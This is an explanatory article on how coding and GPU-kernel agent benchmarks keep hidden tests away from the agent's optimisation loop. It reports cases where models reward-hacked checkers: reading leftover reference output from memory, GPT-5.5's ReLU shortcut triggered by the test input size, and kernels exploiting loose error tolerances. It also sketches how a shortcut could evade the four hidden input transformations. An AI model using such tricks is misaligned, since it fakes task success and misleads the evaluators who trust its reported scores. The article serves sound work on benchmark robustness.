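# Keeping Hidden Tests out of the Optimisation Loop in Coding and GPU-Kernel Agent Benchmarks

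## Agents, GPU kernels and the feedback loop

A coding agent is a language model that edits and runs code over many steps, using tools such as a terminal and a compiler. Researchers evaluate coding agents with benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with software that grades the results. In many tasks, the agent has to make a working program faster. It changes the program, tests and times it, reads the result and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times. If the tests that guide these changes also decide the final score, the score can rise without the program getting better. Benchmark designers therefore hold some tests back until the agent has finished. They differ on how much to hold back and what the agent may learn while it works.

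Much of the evidence comes from GPU kernels. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, and a GPU kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on that chip. Running a large AI model involves launching a long series of kernels. According to *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026), matrix multiplications alone take up 60 to 80% of the GPU time of large transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A faster kernel does the same work with less hardware and electricity. But an expert may need weeks to tune one, because the best way to divide up the calculation depends on the chip's memory, the size of the matrices and the number format.

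How much a faster kernel speeds up the whole model depends on the kernel's share of the running time. By Amdahl's law, if a kernel takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the model becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Making a kernel 1.5 times faster speeds up the model 1.25 times if the kernel took 60% of the time, and less than 1.02 times if it took 5%. The gap can be even larger in real models. In *FastKernels* (2026), agents' kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times faster in isolation, but the models containing them gained at most 1.25 times. A kernel score is therefore a proxy for the model's speed, even when nobody games the benchmark.

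### From code to score

The harness is the software that runs the agent's code, checks its output, times it and reports back. It first compiles the code, then runs it and a trusted reference program on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The comparison must allow small differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) starts from a typical rule: an output x passes if |x − x_ref| ≤ a + r·|x_ref|, where x_ref is the reference output and a and r are small constants. The harness times only the programs that pass. Many fail before then. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 64.2% of one system's kernels compiled and 10.8% were correct.

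The speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the submitted program's, so a speedup of 2 means the submitted program takes half as long. A careful harness times each program repeatedly and takes the median. It may do this for several configurations, such as different input sizes or data types. Most kernel benchmarks combine n speedups by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. If one kernel doubles in speed and another halves, the geometric mean is 1, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 1.25.

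*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes a group of agents in a live competition that, over 12 days, sped up three kernels for a specialised AI chip by factors of 3.75, 11.17 and 19.16. The geometric mean of these speedups is 9.29 and the ordinary average is 11.36.

### Where the final grade can leak in

Jaber and Jaber's optimisation loop is about as simple as such loops get. The agent edits one file, the harness checks and times it, and the edit stays only if the kernel is correct and more than 1% faster than the best so far. A turn takes about 90 seconds, so a night allows 300 to 400 of them. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, writes a similar loop as a formula:

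κₖ ~ M(p, κ*ₖ₋₁, Fₖ₋₁)

The model M produces a new kernel κₖ from the task description p, the best kernel so far κ*ₖ₋₁ and the feedback Fₖ₋₁ from the previous turn. The new kernel replaces κ*ₖ₋₁ if it scores higher.

Any information the agent receives from the evaluation is a verification signal. Optimisation-loop leakage occurs when information about the final evaluation reaches either the agent or the rule that selects its programs while the agent is still optimising. This can happen at six points in a turn.

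The turn starts from the *task description*, which may itself reveal the test. Three of Gallego's descriptions mistakenly disclosed the configuration reserved for the final check, and some winning kernels contained a branch written for that configuration.

An agent may be able to access *stored answers* while it works. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite a harness that left the correct output in GPU memory, where a kernel could fetch it by reading past the end of its own data. Answers can also be online or in a project's version history. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in 2025 that the company Scale AI had caught models looking up benchmark answers on the web. Blocking a site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

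Next the harness runs the program on its *test inputs*. An agent that can read the inputs, or the code that generates them, can tailor the program to their peculiarities. If the program fails, the harness returns an *error message*. The evaluation tool in *KernelShift* (2026) reports which workload failed and why. A programmer needs this information to fix a bug, but each message also reveals part of what the evaluation covers.

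If the program passes, the agent gets *numerical scores*. Separate speedups for each configuration reveal more than a single overall speedup, because the agent can see exactly which cases count and where gains are easiest. Even a result of only "better" or "worse" gives the agent one bit of information, and Gallego derives bounds on how far a score can inflate as these bits accumulate.

The sixth route is *selection of the best candidate*, which requires no message to the agent. Suppose the agent writes 100 programs without any feedback from the final tests, and the designer then submits the one that scores highest on them. The tests have helped choose the program, so its score on them is no longer an unbiased measurement.

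### Lucky readings

An inflated score can come from selecting a lucky measurement, tuning the solution to the measured cases, or using a trick to defeat the checker. Selecting a lucky measurement can inflate the score even when the agent does nothing questionable.

Suppose 100 kernels have the same true speedup s. The harness times each one once, with independent, normally distributed noise of 3%, so the measured speedup of kernel i is s(1 + 0.03zᵢ), where zᵢ is a standard normal draw. The readings are right on average, but the highest one tends to overstate s. A table in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives 5.015 as the expected difference between the largest and smallest of 100 such draws. By symmetry, the expected maximum is half that, about 2.51. The kernel with the highest reading therefore looks 0.03 × 2.51, or about 7.5%, faster than it is, on average. With 10 kernels,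 the expected maximum is 1.54 and the error is about 4.6%.

Usually some candidates really are better than others, so the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate that when true differences and noise are normally distributed, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is v/(v + e). Here v is the variance of the true differences and e is the variance of the independent noise. If true speeds in the example also varied by 3%, the best of 100 would appear about 10.6% above average, and half of that lead would be real.

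Whether 3% is a realistic figure depends heavily on the kernel and the machine. In *KernelShift*, re-timing the same code gave results within about 0.2%. Chun found that repeated runs of an unchanged program, minutes apart, differed by a median of 0.5% for one kernel and 8.5% for another.

Timing the winner again removes this bias. The new reading has its own noise, but that noise played no part in the choice, so it is as likely to be low as high and the reading's expected value is s. One new run can still be off by 3%, but the average of nine has a typical error of 1%. The new runs remove the bias only because they come after the choice. If a designer re-times the ten best of the 100 and then reports the highest new reading, the 4.6% error returns.

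*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) shows the effect in a loop that revised the software around a small language model. Three accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the loop chose them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. A lucky score can also stall a loop. In another run, one abnormally high score became the score to beat, and the next eight candidates failed to beat it.

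Repeating every comparison also helps inside the loop, but it does not eliminate false positives. Late in the competition, Chun's agents compared each candidate with the current best kernel in up to 11 pairs of runs before accepting it. Chun estimates that a change with no real benefit still passed a single such test 7 to 9% of the time, and that early stopping and repeated tests raise that rate.

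### Tuned solutions and fooled checkers

Re-timing does not address the second cause. A kernel might have a very fast path for matrices of size 256 and a slow path for everything else. If the harness only measures size 256, repeated runs will confirm the speedup, because the kernel really is that fast at that size. This is overfitting, whether or not the agent knowingly exploited the evaluation, because the gain depends on particulars of the evaluation and disappears on fresh tests. Detecting it requires a held-out configuration, one that nobody evaluated during the search.

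The competition at first used one fixed set of inputs, and Chun's agents proposed what Chun calls folds, kernels with facts about those inputs written into the code. One fold relied on the position of the token being processed, which was always 137. Chun initially accepted the folds to see how far the score would go. Then the organisers changed the grader to run three different input cases. By Chun's reading, six of the ten folds would have failed on these cases and the other four would have passed. New inputs therefore expose a shortcut only if they vary the property it relies on. Chun banned folds and left them out of the reported results.

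Test questions can have the same effect as configurations. Hu and Tang let models rewrite their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on the same 16 questions. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Rerunning the winner on the same 16 questions would not have revealed the problem, because the luck came from which questions were used.

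The third cause is reward hacking aimed at the checker, in which the agent raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Sometimes this works because the checker is weak. Zhu and colleagues note that random negative inputs reveal nothing about ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. A program that only writes zeros would pass and run very fast. According to *CuTeGen* (2026), models pushed hard for speed often switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which can stay within the allowed error while degrading the output. Fresh inputs of the same kind may not catch this, and the *CuTeGen* team inspected every kernel by hand. A single false speedup can distort a benchmark's average. If nine of ten kernels have a speedup of 1 and the tenth has a false speedup of 1,000, the geometric mean is about 2.

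The border between tuning and cheating is not always clear. Chun counts folds as cheating because a folded kernel no longer computes its function; a fast path for a common size is ordinary engineering if the other sizes still work well. NIST holds that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or meant.

Scores can also be wrong because the tests are too easy to show a difference in speed. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed 1,538 programs that four benchmarks supplied as faster solutions, running each 30 times against the standard solution. Only 94 (6.11%) were significantly faster. In a sample of 308 of the others, 99 contained no meaningful improvement, but 209 had changes that should have helped on more demanding inputs, which better timing alone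 would not have revealed.

### Leakage and contamination

Leakage happens during a run, while training-data contamination happens earlier, when the model is trained on text that contains the task or its solution. A contaminated model can do suspiciously well on its first attempt, before it gets any feedback. The usual defence against contamination is to write new tasks, but this does not stop leakage, because the agent can learn a new test during the run. The same web page can cause contamination if the model was trained on it, or leakage if the agent looks it up during the run.

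Some cases separate the effects of training data from those of the search fairly cleanly. Gallego's tasks use Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs, and training data contains almost no kernels of this kind written in Metal. The search still produced kernels that detected the measured configurations, a behaviour known as fingerprinting. Chun's folds are even harder to attribute to memory because they depended on the inputs of one competition.

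### What feedback buys

Giving the agent no test feedback would guard against leakage, but the agent would probably write far fewer fast, correct kernels. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the model DeepSeek-R1 on one group of tasks from the widely used benchmark of the same name, which has 250 kernel problems. In a single attempt, the model wrote a correct kernel that ran faster than the baseline 36% of the time. Ten rounds of revising its own code without test results raised this to 44%. With error messages, run times and profiling data, it reached 72%, so the feedback added 28 percentage points. Most of that gain probably comes from legitimate debugging, but the same harness supplied the feedback and counted the successes, so the figures cannot show how much of the gain would remain on different tests.

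Benchmark designers face a dilemma because the messages that help an agent find a bug or a bottleneck also reveal what the hidden tests check.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to give agents feedback while keeping the final tests hidden. In its 32 tasks, agents speed up scientific programs on ordinary processors. For eight hours, the agent can call a visible test, meaning one whose content or results it can use while it works. This test typically runs the program on two inputs and reports whether the output is correct, how long the run took and, if it failed, which step failed. The agent cannot see the checking code. Afterwards, a separate program times the submission on private inputs, typically four, which are often larger or freshly randomised. These serve as hidden tests because the agent sees neither their content nor their results until it has finished.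 In most of the tasks, however, the final set also includes the public inputs, so a program tuned to those can still earn part of the reward.

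## Hidden input distributions in KernelBench

One way to hide a test is to keep the size of the inputs and change only their values. Researchers at Meta and Stanford tried this on KernelBench in 2026, after several teams found that models could pass its original check with kernels that skipped the required work.

KernelBench's 250 problems are working programs in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. For each one, the model has to write a replacement that gives the same output in less time. Ouyang and colleagues divided the problems into three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations. A programmer can often speed these up by fusing the chain into one kernel, which avoids writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and reading them back. Level 3 has 50 complete networks. The main score, fast_p,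 is the share of problems on which the replacement is correct and more than p times as fast as the original.

The correctness check uses five sets of random inputs. Ouyang and colleagues tried 100 sets on 100 generated kernels, and the results did not change. The 50 kernels that passed all five tests also passed all 100, and the 19 that gave wrong values failed every time. Five sets therefore seem enough to catch an error that shows up on ordinary inputs. But if every input lies between 0 and 1, adding more sets will not test how a kernel handles negative numbers.

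The input sizes are also fixed. In their first post about the benchmark, Ouyang and colleagues explain that they did not require a kernel to work at other sizes because they wanted models to produce specialised kernels with little effort. The prompt includes the function that generates the test inputs, which shows the model their size and distribution in advance, but not their exact values.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

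In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, named after Nvidia's GPU programming platform. The system used language models to translate PyTorch code into kernels, then improved them with an evolutionary search that kept the fastest variants and combined them into new ones. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations. Sakana AI also released more than 17,000 kernels. The company had already thrown out some early results because the system had cheated by reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

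Outside users who examined the kernels could not reproduce the speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), some kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. Sakana AI then admitted that its search had exploited a memory flaw in the harness, which let some kernels escape the correctness check. The system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, strengthened its harness and promised a revised paper.

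New test inputs do not stop every exploit of this kind. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's maintainers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common trick in which the kernel does nothing and the harness reads its output from memory that still holds the reference program's answer. The reference program would leave the right answer to any new inputs in the same place, so the harness itself needs to be fixed.

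In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a new version of the search on the 200 problems in Levels 1 and 2 and measured an average speedup of 3.13. When they removed the 88 problems they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the removed problems had outputs so close to zero, or that varied so little, that a kernel could pass without doing the calculation. In most, the PyTorch reference was needlessly slow.

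Two of their examples show how different these flaws are. In one problem, an intermediate step applies softmax to lists with only one number. Softmax rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, so this step always gives 1. A kernel that wrote in this value directly scored a 124-fold speedup. In the other, the reference program multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which it builds in full, including all the zeros off the diagonal. The generated kernel only scales each row and runs 51 times faster. Ouyang and colleagues had presented a 13-fold speedup from the same idea as an interesting algorithmic improvement.

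Both kernels give the right answer on any input, so they would have passed tests on hidden inputs. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 comes from removing problems, and some of the gains removed were real improvements over poor baselines. The drop therefore does not measure how many kernels would have failed on new inputs.

For a fairer test, Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, with tasks from a small digit classifier, an image network and the language model Llama. It checks each kernel with several sets of initial weights and several input configurations, and it times kernels in more than one way. Many tasks also cover the backward pass, which calculates the gradients used in training. The best kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. The original claim of 10 to 100 times speedups was based on different tasks,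 so the figures are not directly comparable, but the new speedups are much smaller.

The wider checks in robust-kbench are still visible tests because their results steer the search. After testing each batch of candidates, the search puts correct kernels into the next prompt as examples. It also optimised running time for only one configuration, and some kernels lost their speed advantage on input shapes it had not used.

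### Repairs to the original benchmark

The maintainers repaired KernelBench too. Many of the early problems ran for only a few microseconds, so kernel launch time could hide differences between the kernels. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the problems until most of Levels 1 and 2 took between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100. It also fixed chains of operations that cancelled out, and added an optional input generator that can draw from several distributions, including one with heavy tails and others with only positive values. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated such repairs by having one model attack a benchmark's checker and another patch the weaknesses the first one found.

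The error tolerance remained a problem. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that an all-zero output would pass on 4 of the first 60 Level 1 problems in 16-bit precision. In the softmax problem, each row has 393,216 outputs that add up to 1, so the average output is about 0.0000025, while the checker allows an error of 0.01.

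Two of their generated kernels benefited from this. One wrote only 0.3% of the output and scored a speedup of 283. The other applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored a speedup of 1.74, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result. Both kernels came from ordinary sampling, with no search pushing the models towards these errors. Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring errors relative to the size of the correct output, checking how much of the output the kernel has written and testing known properties, such as the sum of each softmax row.

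### Four distributions and the ReLU shortcut

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, kept KernelBench's problems and input sizes but added a hidden correctness test. In May 2026 they ran seven models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five independent solutions to each problem in a single turn, without seeing test results, and the fastest correct one counted.

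The harness checks each kernel on four versions of the inputs: the original numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by 3 can expose overflow and rounding errors that grow with the size of the numbers. Multiplying by 0.01 tests behaviour near zero, such as division by a very small variance. Changing the sign exposes kernels that only work for positive numbers. The transformations do not change integers or zeros, so a triangular matrix, for example, stays triangular.

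A kernel that fails on any of the four versions counts as incorrect, and its speed does not count towards the average. The harness uses the hidden inputs only to check correctness and measures speed only on the original inputs. The timings therefore stay comparable with earlier KernelBench results, and the hidden inputs add little overhead. Other teams can run the same check on kernels they already have.

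The clearest case is ReLU, or max(0, x), which leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. The example problem in the original KernelBench paper draws its inputs from a normal distribution, where about half the numbers are negative. The ReLU problem that Zhang and colleagues used draws them uniformly from 0 to 1. ReLU changes nothing on these inputs, so a program that just returns its input gives the correct output.

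GPT-5.5 wrote such a shortcut. Its code returns the input unchanged if it has the dimensions used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216. The table shows what happens to two sample numbers in each of the four tests.

| Test inputs | Sample numbers | Correct output | Output of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.7 |
| Multiplied by 3 | 0.6 and 2.1 | 0.6 and 2.1 | 0.6 and 2.1 |
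| Multiplied by 0.01 | 0.002 and 0.007 | 0.002 and 0.007 | 0.002 and 0.007 |
| Multiplied by −1 | −0.2 and −0.7 | 0 and 0 | −0.2 and −0.7 |

Only the last test catches it. Under the original check, the shortcut scored a speedup of 374, the highest in the whole evaluation.

A simple calculation would also have raised suspicion. The input has about 1.6 billion numbers of 4 bytes each, so reading it and writing an output of the same size moves almost 13 gigabytes. The Nvidia H200 used in the experiment can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so a kernel that does the work needs at least 2.7 milliseconds. For such a kernel to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take at least a second. This check can catch absurd speedups but would miss a shortcut that saves 20%.

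For inputs of any other size, GPT-5.5's code calls a proper ReLU kernel, so tests with new sizes would have found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues take the fallback as evidence of deliberate reward hacking. The code is a clear case of fingerprinting, whatever the model intended.

The model wrote this shortcut in one turn, without an optimisation loop. The prompt included the input generator, so the leak came through the task description. A narrow test can therefore inflate scores even when the agent gets no feedback.

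Some failures on the hidden inputs were mistakes a competent programmer could make rather than shortcuts. In another problem, GPT-5.5 calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula needs fewer passes through memory, but it can lose accuracy when it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, but 0.236 on inputs three times as large and 0.089 on inputs a hundred times smaller. Someone has to read the code to find out why a kernel failed the hidden tests.

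### A faster baseline and a stricter test

GPT-5.5 had the best overall result. Its geometric mean speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 under the original protocol to 0.88 under the new one, which means its kernels went from 43% faster than PyTorch to about 12% slower. The other six models scored between 0.47 and 0.80 under the new protocol. The hidden tests caused only part of the fall, because Zhang and colleagues had changed two things at once.

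Zhang and colleagues' other change was to let the PyTorch baseline use Tensor Cores, the special circuits for matrix multiplication in recent Nvidia GPUs. PyTorch can use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers by rounding the numbers to a less precise format, TF32, but the original KernelBench left this setting off. A generated kernel could then gain a large speedup just by using Tensor Cores, which any PyTorch user can turn on with one line of code.

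A faster baseline lowers the score even if the kernel stays the same. Suppose PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds without TF32 and 5.3 milliseconds with it. A kernel that takes 6 milliseconds has a speedup of 1.67 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. GPT-5.5's average score at Level 2 fell by the same amount, from 1.67 to 0.88, when the baseline changed. Adding the hidden tests then lowered the average only to 0.85.

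The hidden tests mattered more at Level 1 than at Level 2. At Level 1 they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline then lowered it to 0.90. On a logarithmic scale, which suits a geometric mean, the hidden tests account for about 38% of the fall at Level 1 and 5% at Level 2. These shares are approximate because the order of the two changes differs between the levels. The contrast makes sense because TF32 speeds up matrix multiplications and convolutions, which dominate the longer chains, whereas the easiest shortcuts are in simple operations such as ReLU.

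The ReLU kernel alone could explain more than a third of the Level 1 drop. Replacing a speedup of 374 with a speedup of 1 lowers a geometric mean of 100 speedups by about 6%, and the total drop was 15%. Because one shortcut on one problem can affect the average this much, the drop is a poor guide to how often models cheat.

The number of affected problems gives a better idea of how widespread the failures were. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original check and failed a hidden one. Of these problems, 26 were at Level 1, seven at Level 2 and two at Level 3. The count includes unintentional numerical errors as well as shortcuts.

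A stricter correctness test can raise the average speedup, because only correct kernels count towards it. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the allowed error from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 solutions fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The stricter limit had mostly removed slow kernels that add up long lists of numbers, where harmless rounding differences build up. Average speedup can therefore be misleading when reported without the share of correct solutions.

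GPT-5.5 did write some fast kernels despite the result of 0.88, beating the stronger baseline on 53% of the problems. In a separate test with the 16-bit format BF16, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, its Level 2 kernels passed the same four-part gate with an average speedup of 1.63. Using stricter checks, Agarwal and colleagues confirmed speedups for a newer model, GPT-5.6, on 22 of 56 Level 1 problems. The median speedup on those 22 was 1.235 over the fastest of three PyTorch baselines.

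A kernel can also gain speed by using more memory, which neither correctness tests nor timings measure. Twenty-eight percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch, which could make them unusable in a model that already fills the GPU's memory.

### Shortcuts that survived

To look for remaining shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the code of all 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and beat the new baseline. Both models flagged the same six kernels. The researchers then read these six and judged four to be hacks, under 1% of the 453, and two to be legitimate. However, each model also flagged kernels that the other accepted, 42 in all. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these 42 to edge cases and to algebraic errors too small to fail the tests.

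One of the four hacks calculates an average over about a billion numbers. For each number, the kernel should use the label for its column, but it uses the label for its row. Because there are so many independent random numbers, the result is still almost the same as the correct average, even when every input is multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. The kernel passed all four tests with a speedup of 8.3×. Inputs with some pattern across rows or columns would probably have exposed the error.

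Another kernel computes a running product over rows of 32,768 numbers. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the product soon becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The kernel stops at that point and leaves the rest of the row as zeros, which made it 4.3 times faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues class this as a hack, although the kernel's answers are right for all ordinary inputs, because a product that has reached zero stays at zero as long as the remaining inputs are finite. Only its speed depends on the distribution. If the inputs ranged from 0 to 3, the product would typically grow and the early stop would save no time. The hidden tests could not show this because the harness timed kernels only on the original inputs.

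The gate also keeps the softmax problem's loose error tolerance, which changing the inputs does not fix. Zhang and colleagues allow an absolute error of 0.001 for 32-bit numbers. The softmax outputs add up to 1 across 393,216 entries, and they stay far below this limit under all four transformations, so a kernel that wrote only zeros would still pass.

For the four hacks, Zhang and colleagues also removed the input generator, exact dimensions and other test settings from the prompt, and described only the general form of the inputs. The new kernels no longer contained the shortcuts. This suggests that withholding the test setup can prevent some of them, but the evidence is weak because the experiment covered only four problems and the researchers do not report what happened when models tried again with the original prompt. Some of the errors, such as the wrong label, might have been ordinary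 bugs that a second attempt would have avoided anyway. Extending the method to all 250 problems would also require writing many of the new descriptions by hand.

### Fixed shapes and secret results

Hiding the dimensions can make kernels slower, because a fast kernel often depends on them. In one Level 2 problem the data has 64 channels, and GPT-5.5 wrote a loop with exactly 64 steps. Because that number is fixed in advance, the compiler can write out all the steps and keep intermediate values in the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times faster than PyTorch. With a variable number of channels, much of this gain could disappear.

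Zhang and colleagues vary the input values but not the shapes because they regard tuning a kernel to a known size as normal engineering, whereas a kernel that relies on positive inputs gives wrong answers on valid data. Their rule is reasonable for a company that runs one model at fixed sizes. Lange and colleagues are more interested in kernels for general use and count failure on other shapes as a weakness. The right rule depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test kernels for fixed sizes or for general use.

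The four transformations protect the score only if the model does not tune its code to them. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the harness reported which hidden distribution had failed, an agent working over several turns could adjust the kernel to that distribution without fixing the underlying bug.

A small change would let the ReLU shortcut pass all four tests. After learning that the negated inputs had failed, the agent could check the sign of the first number, return the input unchanged if that number was positive, and run the proper kernel otherwise. This would pass because the numbers in each test are either all non-negative or all non-positive. The shortcut would keep most of its false speedup, since the harness times only the original inputs, but it would still be wrong on the mix of positive and negative numbers that a real network produces.

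Even an agent without feedback could use this trick now that the four transformations are public. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models could anticipate fixed tests. They suggest having a language model read each finished kernel, identify what the kernel assumes about its inputs and write new tests against those assumptions. This would take more computing time per kernel, and in a longer optimisation run the results would also have to stay hidden from the agent.

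## Longer runs on KernelBench and ALE-Bench

The models in KernelBench-Verified wrote each kernel in a single turn. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by researchers at Weco AI, studied agents over 100 steps. The researchers later reprinted the full paper in an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Their agents improved programs by testing them against a visible score, the proxy. To check whether the gains were real, the researchers also scored the programs on a second evaluation that the agents never saw.

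Zhao and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in five variants of the same agent, which differ only in whether and when the agent stops to review its own work. The full design has 2,385 runs, with three for each combination of model, variant and task across 53 tasks.

### Two kinds of hidden evaluation

Forty-three of the tasks come from KernelBench. The proxy score is the kernel's speedup when run on its own. For the real score, the researchers put the kernel into a complete model and measured how fast the model trained. The kernel therefore also has to work with the rest of the model. A kernel that switches off gradient calculation, for example, can pass an isolated test but is useless for training.

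The other ten tasks come from *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. Its 40 problems have no known exact solution, so contestants compete for the best score. In one, a program chooses 50 of 1,000 food orders and plans a route that collects each order before delivering it, with shorter routes scoring better. The benchmark's lighter version has ten problems, each with five fixed public cases and typically hundreds of private ones.

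The Weco AI study used the score on a small public set of cases as the proxy and the score on the full private set as the real score. Imajuku and colleagues produce both sets with the same generator, so the private score shows whether a program works on more cases of the same kind, whereas the KernelBench training runs test kernels in a new use.

### What the percentages count

Zhao and colleagues label a run as reward hacking if the proxy improves and the real score does not. For kernels, this means the isolated speedup is above 1 but either the training speedup is 1 or less or the training run fails. "Proxy-only gain" is a more neutral name, since the rule does not depend on how the gain came about. By this rule, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs had proxy-only gains.

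These two figures apparently pool all three models and all five variants. For the basic agent, which never reviews its work, the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%. On KernelBench, the basic agent's rate ranged from 70.5% with GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% with Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate but the largest average difference between proxy and real improvement, so the ranking of models depends on whether one measures how often they fail or by how much.

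The best-known result of the study is a rise from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. It covers KernelBench only. The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but the results section describes them as the gap between the success rates on the proxy and on the real task. The two measures are related as follows:

share with a proxy gain − share with a real gain = share with only a proxy gain − share with only a real gain

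The gap is therefore smaller than the rate of proxy-only gains whenever some kernels speed up training without improving the proxy. This could explain why the figure at step 100 is 57.8% rather than 73.8%, although the two figures may also cover different runs.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the legitimate gains and the later ones increasingly select exploits. The gap could also grow without such a shift, simply because more runs find something that raises the proxy. Suppose that 40% of runs have a proxy gain at step 10 and 14% have a real gain, and that these shares rise to 90% and 32% by step 100. The gap grows from 26 to 58 points, but at both steps about 35% of the runs with a proxy gain also have a real one.

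Because the rule has no margin for noise, it can also label legitimate kernels as hacks. For example, if a kernel accounts for 1% of training time and becomes 1.5 times faster, training speeds up by only 0.33%, by Amdahl's law. If the measured training speedup has normally distributed noise of 1%, it will be 1 or below about 37% of the time, and the rule will label the kernel a hack.

Zhao and colleagues equate reward hacking on ALE-Bench with overfitting to the public test cases, which an agent can do without ever looking for a shortcut.

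The failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. In an independent check, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) took programs that four search systems had improved on ALE-Bench's public cases over 100 iterations and rescored them on the private cases. Of 30 results, 9 improved, 9 got worse and 12 did not change. Counting only the programs that got worse gives a failure rate of 30%. Adding those that did not change, as the Weco AI rule would if their public scores had risen, gives 70%. Results also varied between systems on the same problem. On one, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

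*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) had reported no significant overfitting on the same ten problems. Submitting the program with the best public score for each problem gave an average private score of 1,923.5. Choosing the best of the top five programs by private score would have raised this only to 1,927.0. The five therefore did about equally well on private cases, but this comparison would miss overfitting that all five shared.

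Long searches on public cases can produce real gains. When Imajuku and colleagues let models refine their programs for four hours using public feedback, the average private score rose by more than 400 points on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 3,500. *Organon* (2026) reports a private average of 2,478.6 on the ten lighter problems, 20.5% above the best competing search method. The research agent AIRA2's test scores also rose in longer searches. A program's private score can rise while its public score rises even faster, so a widening gap between the two does not mean that the extra steps were wasted.

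Extra steps also do not reliably remove the gap. On the larger programming tasks in SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found a gap between visible and hidden test results throughout the search. In several settings, the most severe gaps grew as the search went on.

### Asking the agent to check itself

The five variants tested a remedy called retrospection, in which the agent pauses, reviews its code changes and scores, and judges whether it is exploiting the benchmark. If it thinks so, later prompts include that warning. The tests and scoring stay the same. In three variants, each step triggers a review with a fixed probability, and in a fourth, every new best proxy score triggers one.

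| When the agent reviews its work | Expected reviews in 100 steps | Proxy-only gains on KernelBench | Proxy-only gains on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% chance after each step | 10 | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance after each step | 15 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% chance after each step | 20 | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | Varies | 59.1% | 64.8% |

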